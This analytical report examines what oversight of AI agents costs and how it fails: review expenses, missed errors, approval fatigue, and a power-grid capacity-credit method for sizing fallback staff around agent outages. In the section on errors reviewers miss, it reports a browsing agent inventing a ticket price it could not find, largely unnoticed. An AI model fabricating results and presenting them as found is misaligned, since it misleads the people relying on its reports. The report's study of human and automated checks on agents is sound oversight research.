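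The win rate is also a strict standard. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only that 29%, which is 18% of all tasks, the cost with one try would fall from $307 to $151.

Other simplifications favour the agent. The tasks came with complete instructions, which someone in a real firm would have to write, and GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were shorter and vaguer. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all its tasks.

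### Checking time in firms

Oversight includes checking agents' work, monitoring them as they run, approving their actions and stepping in. In McKinsey's banking example, oversight costs about three to four times as much as the tokens, so making tokens free would cut the variable cost by a quarter at most. In a similar case, opening accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of runs. If the same cost proportions hold there and experts review 15% of runs, each review costs roughly 19 to 25 times as much as the tokens for one run.

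McKinsey also gives an example for the whole account-opening process, in which two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents. The cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, a fivefold reduction. This exceeds the 4.2-fold limit in the GDPval example, but that limit applies only when experts review everything. The figures are a consultancy's illustration, and McKinsey does not name a bank that achieved them.

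Anthropic's report *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August its employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%.

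The summary also says that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as a share of delays, not of session time, which is a weaker claim. A waiting agent uses little computing power, but if people are the bottleneck, adding agents gets little more work done.

The quality of Anthropic's code does not seem to have suffered. According to the same summary, engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. However, engineers only reverse mistakes they notice, so this comparison leaves out any they missed.

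Surveys of other firms show that checking AI's work takes substantial time, but they don't give a reliable figure for agents, because they all rely on people's estimates of their own time and most cover AI tools in general. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 office workers, who estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week (*Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week*, 2026). According to rawveg's *Botsitting*, the same workers spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. If the 11 hours don't already allow for this, the net saving is 4.6 hours. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review* and BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* report that a smaller share of the time saved is lost. BetaNews adds that 77% of daily users review AI work at least as carefully as human work.

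Some of the checking also falls on people who never used the AI. Accounting Today describes a survey of 1,150 US employees in which 40% had received low-quality AI work from others in the past month. They spent nearly two hours on each instance, at an estimated cost of $186 a month per person. A firm that asks only the sender how much time AI saved would miss this cost.

### Checking a sample

A firm can save money by checking only some of its agents' work. Suppose it checks a random share s of outputs, has a person redo the failures it finds, and loses an amount L whenever it uses a wrong output. Its average cost per task is

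C + s × [k + (1 − R) × H] + (1 − s) × (1 − R) × L

The cost rises or falls in a straight line as s increases. If checking one output is worthwhile, checking all of them is cheapest, and if it isn't, checking none is. The check is worthwhile when

L > H + k ÷ (1 − R)

With the GDPval costs and an agent that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is $361 + $86 ÷ 0.1, or $1,221. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, it is $8,961. A firm that doesn't bear the whole loss has a reason to check less than these thresholds imply.

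Random sampling is therefore never the cheapest way to catch errors, but it is useful for measuring how common they are. If a firm checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs are wrong, assuming its reviewers miss no errors. The 300 reviews would cost $25,800, or $2.58 a task when spread over 10,000 tasks.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

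A firm can save money by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and that some warning sign appears in 20% of all outputs, including four-fifths of the wrong ones. At $86 per check and $361 per redone task, checking only the outputs with the sign and redoing the failures costs 0.2 × $86 + 0.08 × $361, or $46 a task, compared with $122 if the firm checks everything. The selective check saves $76 a task but misses errors on 2% of tasks, so it is cheaper overall as long as a missed error costs less than about $3,800. A sign that works this well is hard to find, because plausible wrong work often has nothing unusual about it.

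*The Stochastic Gap* calculates the trade-off for a purchasing department. Its formula, in simplified notation, is

Cost per case = a × T + (h − a) × N + λ × E

where T is the average number of decisions in a case, N is the number a rule sends to a person, and E is the number the agent gets wrong without review. A decision costs a if the agent makes it and h if a person does, and λ is the penalty for an error. Sending more decisions to people raises N and lowers E.

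The data were a multinational's records of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. A simple simulated agent learned from the first 80% of cases and always chose the most common next step. A rule sent a decision to a person if the situation was rare, if a lot of money was at stake, or if the next step had varied widely in past cases. The table shows the results on the remaining cases with an increasingly loose limit on that variation.

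| Rule | Human decisions per case | Cases completed correctly | Completed correctly with no human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Switching from the strict rule to the loose one saves 1.12 human decisions per case, but 10.4 more cases per hundred fail. If a human decision costs $5 and the agent's decisions are practically free, the loose rule is cheaper only if a failed case costs less than about $54.

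The low success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The simulated agent was much cruder than a language model, and a decision counted as correct only if it matched what happened next in the records. The study also assumes that every human decision is correct, so its results are a best case for human review.

The study also shows that the share of steps an agent can handle is a misleading guide to how much human attention the work needs, because a single uncertain step is enough to bring a person into the case. In the full records, 72.2% of steps passed the medium rule, but only 49.6% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. With the strict rule, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

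### Automated tests and AI reviewers

For software, automated tests can do much of the checking at little cost. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. Because agents' code is hard to review, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Earlier research cited in the paper found code that passed its tests but still didn't work. Tests cover only what whoever wrote them thought to test, so developers who treat them as a guarantee may miss other errors.

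The developers also did much of their oversight before there was anything to review. They set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. OpenAI's calculation includes none of the time this took.

An AI reviewer can examine work that no fixed test covers. OpenAI trained a model to grade GDPval tasks, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. The experts' disagreement also shows that professional work often has no single right verdict, which makes it hard to count the errors a reviewer misses.

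AI review still has a cost. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviews its coding agent's code, now about 90% written by Claude. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

### Errors that human reviewers miss

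So far the formulas have assumed a perfect reviewer. If a reviewer accepts a share m of wrong outputs, the cost with one try becomes

C + k + (1 − R) × (1 − m) × H + (1 − R) × m × L

and checking is worthwhile only if

L > H + k ÷ [(1 − R) × (1 − m)]

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large m can be. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three everyday tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare prices for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent made up a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

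The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a short explanation with citations, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The list took longest, at about nine minutes for each wrong answer. Each type of summary had its own tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

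The third study compared a new interface based on that list with the existing one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old. Working back from the reported averages to individual answers shows that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so m was 46% for both. The new interface improved accuracy only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. It also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

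The next table shows the effect of m for an agent that is right 80% of the time. It uses the GDPval costs and assumes that computing is free and that each escaped error costs $1,000.

| Errors missed | Errors escaping per 100 tasks | Review and rework per task | Total with losses | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $158 | $158 | $791 |
| 20% | 4 | $144 | $184 | $899 |
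| 46% | 9.2 | $125 | $217 | $1,157 |
| 80% | 16 | $100 | $260 | $2,511 |

Using all of the agent's work unchecked would lose $200 a task, so a reviewer who misses 46% of errors costs more than they save. The table probably overstates the problem for careful reviews, because participants in the third study spent about four minutes on each answer, compared with 109 minutes for a GDPval expert. None of these studies measured how many errors a two-hour review misses.

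### Approval fatigue

Reviewers also get worse when they have to make many small decisions. Coding agents often ask permission before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

To test how well people check an agent's requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had been.

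The testers added little to the AI check, catching only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted every session dozens of times.

Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing human approval with the AI check by default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own systems. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start. Users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual requests. A firm might therefore catch more by asking people about a few important choices than about every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

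Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight as firms now practise it wears down the people doing it. Overseers stop paying attention, tend to accept what an automated system suggests, and lose skills they no longer use. If so, m rises over months as well as within a session. They propose designing the work around the overseer, with deliberate pauses at important moments, rotation between roles, and practice that keeps skills up.

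The two positions are compatible, because a firm could use an AI check for routine commands and spend the time it saves on the kind of review that Mitchell and colleagues want. However, their remedies also cost money, and they argue from earlier research without measuring how many more errors their proposals would catch.

### Review that lowers accuracy

A reviewer can also reject good work. If a person then redoes it, the firm pays H unnecessarily, and the new version may be worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person to a good AI system can therefore make the results worse, though this doesn't mean that people do worse with AI than without it.

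Review becomes more likely to add more errors than it removes as agents improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good outputs to reject. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer misses 46% of its errors, and the person who redoes rejected work gets it right 90% of the time. Review then corrects about one output in a hundred. If the reviewer wrongly rejects more than about 10% of good outputs, redoing them introduces more errors than review corrects. With the older interface in the third study, participants rejected 2 of 24 correct answers, or 8%.

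A firm can measure both kinds of mistake by mixing outputs it already knows are right or wrong into its reviewers' work, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. If reviewers catch few of the planted errors, the firm can give them fewer outputs and more time for each, or stop paying for the review.

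## Capacity credit: how many people an agent fleet can replace

Checking keeps bad work out of use, but a firm still needs people to do the work when agents are down or return something unusable. How many it needs depends on when the agents fail and whether they fail together, so a fleet that does 95% of a year's work might let the firm release most of its staff or none of them. Power planners answer the same question for a new wind farm by calculating its capacity credit, which is the dependable capacity the farm can replace without changing reliability, divided by the farm's full capacity.

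### Measuring the risk of a shortfall

Planners first need a measure of reliability. The loss-of-load probability is the chance that demand exceeds the available supply in a given hour. Adding up these probabilities over a year gives the loss-of-load expectation, the number of hours in which planners expect a shortage. Expected unserved energy also takes account of how large the shortages are. In the notation of Zachary, Wilson and Dent (2019), in *The integration of variable generation and storage into electricity capacity markets*,

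Loss-of-load expectation = Σ P(Xₜ < Dₜ)

Expected unserved energy = Σ E[max(Dₜ − Xₜ, 0)]

where Xₜ is supply in hour t, Dₜ is demand, P is a probability and E is an average over everything that might happen. If supply falls 50 MW short for four hours of a year and 400 MW short for one, the year has five hours of shortage and 600 MWh of unserved energy. If it fell 400 MW short in all five hours, 2,000 MWh would go unserved, but the number of hours would be the same.

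A reliability standard sets a limit on one of these measures. A common standard in North America allows a shortage on one day in ten years. Ireland's standard in 2004 allowed eight hours of shortage a year.

To find the probabilities, planners list the possible combinations of working and broken plants. Suppose a small grid has two 100 MW plants, and each is broken 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both work 90.25% of the time, one works 9.5% of the time, and neither works 0.25% of the time. The loss-of-load probability is 0.25% if demand is 100 MW, but 9.75% if demand is 150 MW, because one plant is then not enough.

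### From risk to capacity credit

An engineer at General Electric, Garver (1966), in *Effective Load Carrying Capability of Generating Units*, showed how to value a single plant in these terms. Its effective load-carrying capability (ELCC) is the extra demand the grid can serve because of the plant, at the same risk as before. Dividing this by the plant's full capacity gives its capacity credit. Garver estimated it with graphs, but planners now use computers. A task force of engineers recommended the following steps for wind (Keane, Milligan and colleagues (2011), in *Capacity Value of Wind Power*):

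1. Calculate the loss-of-load expectation from the existing plants and hourly demand. If necessary, adjust demand so that the grid just meets its standard.
2. Subtract the wind farm's output from demand in each hour and calculate again. The risk is now lower.
3. Raise demand by the same amount in every hour until the risk returns to its old level. That amount is the wind farm's ELCC.

If a 100 MW wind farm lets demand rise by 30 MW, its capacity credit is 30%. Planners can also hold demand fixed and remove dependable plants until the risk returns to its level before the wind farm was added. This version suits a firm better because its workload is given and it wants to know how many people it can release.

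A plant's credit is usually lower than its availability. Garver's approximation shows why. It assumes that every additional M megawatts of reserve divides the risk of a shortage by e, or about 2.7. If a plant produces w megawatts with probability p and nothing the rest of the time,

ELCC = −M × ln[(1 − p) + p × e^(−w/M)]

For a 100 MW plant that is available 95% of the time, this gives 94 MW if M is 200, 86 MW if M is 50, and 58 MW if M is 20. M tends to be large on a big grid, where losing 100 MW matters little. On a small grid, the same breakdown can cause a shortage by itself, so the plant replaces a much smaller amount of dependable capacity even though it breaks down no more often.

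*Capacity Value of Additional Generation* (Dent and Zachary, 2013) expresses this as a general rule that a source is worth its average output minus a deduction for variability. For small additions that are independent of the rest of the grid, the deduction is proportional to the variance of the output. Doubling a plant's size quadruples its variance, so one 200 MW plant is worth less than two independent 100 MW plants. An older method credited each plant with its capacity multiplied by its availability. *The Evolution of Resource Accreditation* (Douville, 2026) reports that models based on the loss-of-load probability give conventional plants less credit than that, even if their breakdowns are random and unrelated.

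Timing can reduce the credit further. In data from Minnesota, Keane and colleagues found almost no hourly correlation between wind and demand (−0.16), but when they sorted the data into ten bands and compared the bands' averages, the correlation was −0.91. Wind tends to be low when the grid needs it most, and a planner who looked only at the hourly correlation would miss this. A likely reason for the pattern is that the weather systems behind extreme demand often bring calm air.

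### Average and marginal credit

The average credit of a technology is the dependable capacity that all its units together can replace, divided by their total capacity. The marginal credit is the same ratio for the next small addition. The two can differ considerably. In a study of Ireland summarised by Keane and colleagues, the first 500 MW of wind had a credit of 34%, so it replaced 170 MW of conventional plant. With 1,500 MW of wind, the average credit was 23%, and the total replaced was 345 MW. The last 1,000 MW therefore replaced only 175 MW, a credit of 17.5%.

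PJM, which runs the grid from the Mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, publishes a marginal credit for each technology and uses it to decide how much capacity each plant can sell in its auctions. PJM (2025) began with a simulated grid that just met the one-day-in-ten-years standard and had 1,809.3 MWh of expected unserved energy a year. Adding 100 MW of perfect capacity, which never fails, reduced this by 40.6 MWh. Adding 100 MW of onshore wind reduced it by 16.5 MWh, so onshore wind's credit for 2027/28 was 16.5 ÷ 40.6, or 41%. *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that for very small additions this ratio is the same as the marginal ELCC.

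The table compares the ratings in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* with its latest auction ratings, from *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. The last two columns come from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*, and PJM describes them as indicative only.

| Technology | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | 2035/36 | 2042/43 |
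|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Gas combined cycle | 79% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 37% | 28% | 18% |
| Tracking solar | 14% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| 4-hour storage | 59% | 57% | 23% | 19% |
| 10-hour storage | 78% | 76% | 51% | 47% |

Wind's rating falls as the wind fleet grows because more of the remaining shortage risk comes from days when wind produces less. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) illustrates this with two cold days in January 2014. Onshore wind did well on the 7th and worse on the 8th. As the model adds wind farms, days like the 7th cause fewer shortages, so a larger share of the risk comes from days like the 8th, when more wind farms would help little. The same can happen to solar within a single day. In an example from Potomac Economics' *How should RTOs determine the amount of capacity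 different types of resources*, solar's marginal credit falls to 8% once most of the critical hours are in the evening.

The growth of one technology explains only part of the table. PJM also expects more extreme winter demand until 2032, and batteries perform poorly in long winter shortages. Wind's rating rises to 41% in 2031/32 before it falls. Changes elsewhere in the system can also move a rating quickly. Between 2026/27 and 2027/28, the rating for demand response (customers who agree to use less power when asked) rose from 69% to 92%, mainly because PJM began to count it at all hours of the day. As a side effect, the rating for 4-hour storage rose from 50% to 58%, since batteries could now start discharging later in a shortage. For this reason, *Capacity Value of Solar Power and Other Variable Generation* (2020) warns against using the same capacity-value figure in different circumstances.

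A firm can use average credit to estimate how many people its present fleet can replace, and marginal credit to estimate whether buying more agents would release anyone else. Douville says marginal ratings give investors the most efficient signal, and four US grid operators have adopted them. But marginal ratings give no credit for problems that earlier additions have already solved, so a firm might still need all the agents it has even if the next one would release nobody.

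### The same calculation for agents

For a fleet of agents,

Capacity credit = (N₀ − N₁) ÷ A

where N₀ is the number of people the firm needs to meet its service standard without agents, N₁ is the number it needs with them, and A is the number of people whose output would equal the agents' full output. To find N₁, the firm subtracts the agents' usable output from its workload in each hour, then removes people one at a time until one more removal would break the standard.

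The firm needs three kinds of data for this:

- its workload, hour by hour
- each agent's usable output over the same hours, so that the firm can see which agents fail together and whether they fail at busy times
- a service standard, such as a limit on the share of days when work goes undone

Work that a reviewer rejects counts as undone until someone redoes it. Work with errors that escape review counts as finished, so the firm needs a separate limit on those errors.

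The data should cover every step the work passes through. In a New York study that Keane and colleagues describe, 3,300 MW of wind had a capacity credit of 8%, or 270 MW, because congested transmission lines kept much of the power from reaching the places that needed it. Without that constraint, the credit would have been 22%. An agent fleet can have the same problem if all its work must pass through a few busy reviewers.

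The history also needs to be long, because the answer depends on rare bad periods. Dent and Zachary had seven years of British data, but high demand had coincided with poor wind so rarely that their results were very uncertain. In the Minnesota study, credits ranged from about 5% to just over 20%, depending on the year of weather and the amount of wind. *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, by PJM's chief economist, Graf (2025), describes how PJM extends its records by combining 31 years of weather, 13 shifts of the calendar and 100 draws of plant performance into 40,300 simulated years.

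Firms have much less evidence. If a firm switches to a new model every few months, its records may be of little use for judging the agents it now runs. To be 95% confident that shortfalls occur on no more than 1% of days, it would need about 300 days in a row without one, which is more than a year of working days. This assumes the days are independent.

### An office with 100 tasks a day

Suppose an office receives 100 tasks every day and each person can do 10 a day. People never fail, no work can wait, and checking takes no time. Without agents, the office needs 10 people. It then buys agents that can do all 100 tasks but are available on only 95% of days. Its service standard allows unfinished work on at most 1% of days.

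If the agents all fail together, the office needs all 10 people on the 5% of days when the agents are down. With only nine, it would leave work undone on those days, which breaks the standard. The office can't release anyone, so the agents' capacity credit is zero even though they do 95% of the work.

Now suppose the agents are split into two halves that fail independently, each doing 50 tasks a day. The chance that both are down is 0.05², or 0.25%, which is within the standard. The chance that exactly one is down is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so the office has to cover for the loss of one half. That takes 5 people, so the office can release the other 5, and the credit is 50%.

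With ten independent groups that each do 10 tasks, the chance that exactly k groups are down is given by the binomial formula

P(k) = [10! ÷ (k! × (10 − k)!)] × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Each person can replace one group, so the office leaves work undone whenever more groups are down than it has people.

| k | Chance that exactly k groups are down | Chance of undone work with k people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.87% | 40.13% |
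| 1 | 31.51% | 8.61% |
| 2 | 7.46% | 1.15% |
| 3 | 1.05% | 0.10% |

Two people would narrowly miss the standard, so the office keeps three and the credit is 70%. If the standard were 1.2% instead of 1%, two would be enough and the credit would be 80%. The credit jumps like this in small offices because they can't release a fraction of a person. In an office ten times as large, with 100 independent groups, 11 people could cover for the agents, and the credit would be 89%. As the number of independent groups grows, the credit approaches the agents' 95% availability.

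Both fleets with independent parts meet the standard, but they leave very different numbers of tasks undone on a bad day. The fleet with two halves and 5 people leaves 50 undone, while the fleet with ten groups and 3 people usually leaves 10. Over a year of 250 working days, the expected totals are about 31 and 3 undone tasks, respectively.

The office could also keep spare agents in place of people. If it added a third independent group the size of each half, it would leave work undone only when at least two of the three groups were down. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%, so the office would meet its standard without any people. With ten groups plus three spares, the chance would be 0.3%. Because agents are cheap, spares could be an inexpensive alternative to fallback staff, but they add nothing if whatever stops the other agents stops them too.

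### Absent staff and time for checking

Agents that fail together get zero credit partly because people are assumed never to fail. Suppose instead that each person is absent on 5% of days, independently of everyone else. Without agents, the office needs 13 people so that at least 10 turn up on 99% of days. The next table shows what happens as the office adds agents that all fail together.

| Tasks a day the agents can do | People needed | People released | Average credit |
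|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 11 | 2 | 100% |
| 50 | 11 | 2 | 40% |
| 100 | 11 | 2 | 20% |

The first agents are as good as people here, because they cover for absent staff and are seldom down when several people are missing. Once the agents can do 20 tasks a day, most of the remaining risk is on days when they are down, when more agents of the same kind can't help. The marginal credit is then zero, but a fleet that can do all 100 tasks still has an average credit of 20%. Wind's rating falls on PJM's grid for much the same reason.

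Checking also takes staff time. In OpenAI's GDPval study, reviewing an output took on average 27% as long as doing the task. If every output needs such a review, the office needs 2.7 people for checking even on a day when all its agents work. Fallback staff could do this on ordinary days, but on bad days they must also do the failed agents' work. With two independent halves and perfect attendance, one failure creates work for 5 people, and checking the other half's output takes another 1.35, so the office would need 7 people instead of 5. The credit would fall from 50% to 30%. With ten groups, the office would need 5 people instead of 3, and the credit would fall from 70% to 50%.

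### Work that can wait

A queue of waiting work acts as a kind of storage, so it can raise the agents' capacity credit. Zachary and colleagues call managing electricity demand "virtual storage" because, like a battery, it can help only for a limited time.

Take the office whose agents all fail together, and assume again that people never fail and checking takes no time. Suppose also that each day's outage is independent of the day before, that tasks can wait until the end of the next day, and that the agents can do 200 tasks a day when catching up. Work is now late only if the agents are down two days in a row. The chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25%, so the office can release all 10 people, and the credit rises from 0% to 100%.

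This result depends on outages being short. If an outage lasts D days and work can wait w days, the tasks from the first D − w days fall due before the agents return. The staff have D days to do them, so to keep everything on time the office needs

People = 10 × (D − w) ÷ D

and the credit is w ÷ D, up to a maximum of 100%. The table shows the credit when the office plans for outages of different lengths.

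| Length of outage | No work can wait | Work can wait 1 day | Work can wait 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 days | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 10 days | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Batteries follow the same pattern. In PJM's 2029/30 ratings, the credit rises from 57% for 4-hour storage to 76% for 10-hour storage. Later ratings are lower, mainly because winter shortages last many hours, and 4-hour batteries lose the most credit.

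A queue also has to empty before it can absorb another outage. If the agents could do only 100 tasks a day, they would never clear the backlog from the first outage, and work would be late as soon as the second began. PJM's simulations include a similar problem during multi-day cold spells. Batteries run down on the first day and can't recharge overnight because demand stays high, so they are still empty on the second. An agent fleet therefore needs spare capacity to clear the backlog after an outage, and so do the people who check its work.

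Zachary and colleagues also show that additional storage is worth less on a grid that already has a lot of it. Similarly, a firm that already lets work pile up when staff are on holiday has less room to do so when its agents are down.

Deferring work also makes the choice of service standard more important. Zachary and colleagues argue that counting hours of shortage is a poor measure for a grid with storage, because an operator can use its batteries to end the mildest shortages while leaving the worst unchanged. The office can do something similar. Suppose its agents are down for five days at a time, on 5% of days overall, and work can wait one day. Keeping everything on time takes 8 people. With 7, the office can spread the delay so that 50 tasks are late in each outage. These come from two days, so 2% of days have late work and the office breaks its 1% standard. It can instead let most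 of the third day's tasks run late and keep the other days' tasks on time. Then 90 tasks are late, but they all come from one day, so the office meets its standard. A limit on the number of late tasks, which is the equivalent of expected unserved energy, would favour spreading the delay.

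## Failures that strike many agents at once

With agents down 5% of the time, the office with 100 tasks a day could release seven of its ten people if ten groups of agents failed independently, but nobody if they all failed together. Real fleets fall between these two cases, because some failures stop a single agent and others are common-cause failures, in which one event or shared weakness makes many agents fail together.

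### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe this mixture with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of every unit's failures comes from causes that stop all the units at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n units is down for a share q of the time,

Chance that all n are down ≈ βq + [(1 − β) × q]ⁿ

Adding units shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged. If q is 5% and β is 10%, two units are both down 0.70% of the time, and ten are all down 0.50% of the time.

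The table applies the model to the office's ten groups of agents. As before, the service standard allows unfinished work on at most 1% of days.

| Time each group is down | β | Days when all are down | People needed | Capacity credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | almost none | 3 | 70% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 3 | 70% |
| 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 10 | 0% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 1.25% | 10 | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | almost none | 4 | 60% |

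The agents in the last row fail four times as often as those in the row above, yet they can replace six people, while the more reliable agents can replace none. If common failures alone exceed the standard, the office needs enough people to do all the work, no matter how many groups it has.

The second row looks better than it is because a standard that counts only days leaves out the number of undone tasks. With three people, the office leaves 70 tasks undone whenever all the agents are down, so the expected total rises from about 3 undone tasks a year to about 90. The model is also crude, because it doesn't include failures that stop half the fleet.

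### Provider outages

Agents that depend on one provider all stop when its service goes down. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of such incidents from status pages and other reports. For January 2025 to October 2026, it lists 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at companies that build AI models. The last two columns below come from Wu's totals.

| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length | Share of the period |
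|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours | 5.5% |
| xAI | 61 | 234 | 3.8 hours | 1.5% |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 48 | 2.4 hours | 0.3% |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are close to the 5% in the office example, but they probably overstate what one firm would experience, because incidents can overlap and may affect only some models or users. OpenAI notes on its status page that availability varies with a customer's subscription, model and features. Some other providers may have low figures because they report fewer of their problems.

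*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers eight services from three providers up to August 2024. The typical incident lasted about an hour and more than 90% ended within ten hours, but 6 to 8% lasted over a day. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. For a firm that works the same hours, this timing lowers the agents' capacity credit, much as calm weather at times of high demand lowers the capacity credit of wind power.

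Outages also seem to have become more common. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the number of days with unusually many user complaints about four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

The cost of an outage depends on what the agents were doing. Wu studied accounts that run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at an AI provider, the number of accounts releasing new programs fell by about a third, while existing programs kept trading as usual. Over four days the shortfall was about 15%, so some of the work was delayed rather than lost. A firm whose agents answer customers directly would have no finished programs to fall back on.

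### Withdrawals and updates

A provider can also lose permission to offer a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

Nineteen days is 5% of a year, so a fleet that could run only on those models would have had as much downtime in one stretch as the office has in a year. A queue would have helped little, since by the formula in the previous section, agents whose work could wait five days would have had a credit of 5 ÷ 19, or 26%. A firm that could switch to an older model or another provider might have lost some quality but kept most of its output.

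Failures caused by model updates are harder to notice than outages because the service keeps running. If a new version of a model handles one kind of invoice wrongly, every agent that uses it starts making the same mistake on the same day. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes standard terms for incidents in which a model's output goes wrong without any error message. Data on how often such incidents happen are scarce.

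Sampling may take days to reveal such a change. Suppose an update spoils 5% of an office's 100 daily tasks, and the office checks ten at random. The chance that a day's sample contains at least one spoiled task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the first one turns up after two and a half days on average. By then the agents have spoiled about 12 tasks, and a reviewer who sees one error may not realise it is part of a pattern. Where a provider allows it, a firm can stay on a fixed version and test the new one on old tasks before switching.

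### Repeated tries by one model

Agents can also fail together because they run the same model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly. A model passed a family only if it answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average.

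If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The models passed more than that because their failures clustered. If all of a model's failures fell in the 14% of families it didn't pass, it failed about one try in five in those families.

Repeated tries are not independent, because they share the model's training, its instructions and the question itself. Only the randomness in how the model chooses its words differs between tries. The same is true of a hundred agents running one model, so if one of them fails on an unusual case, many of the others are likely to fail on it too.

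The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the clustering of failures is consistent with METR's results, in which most sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed.

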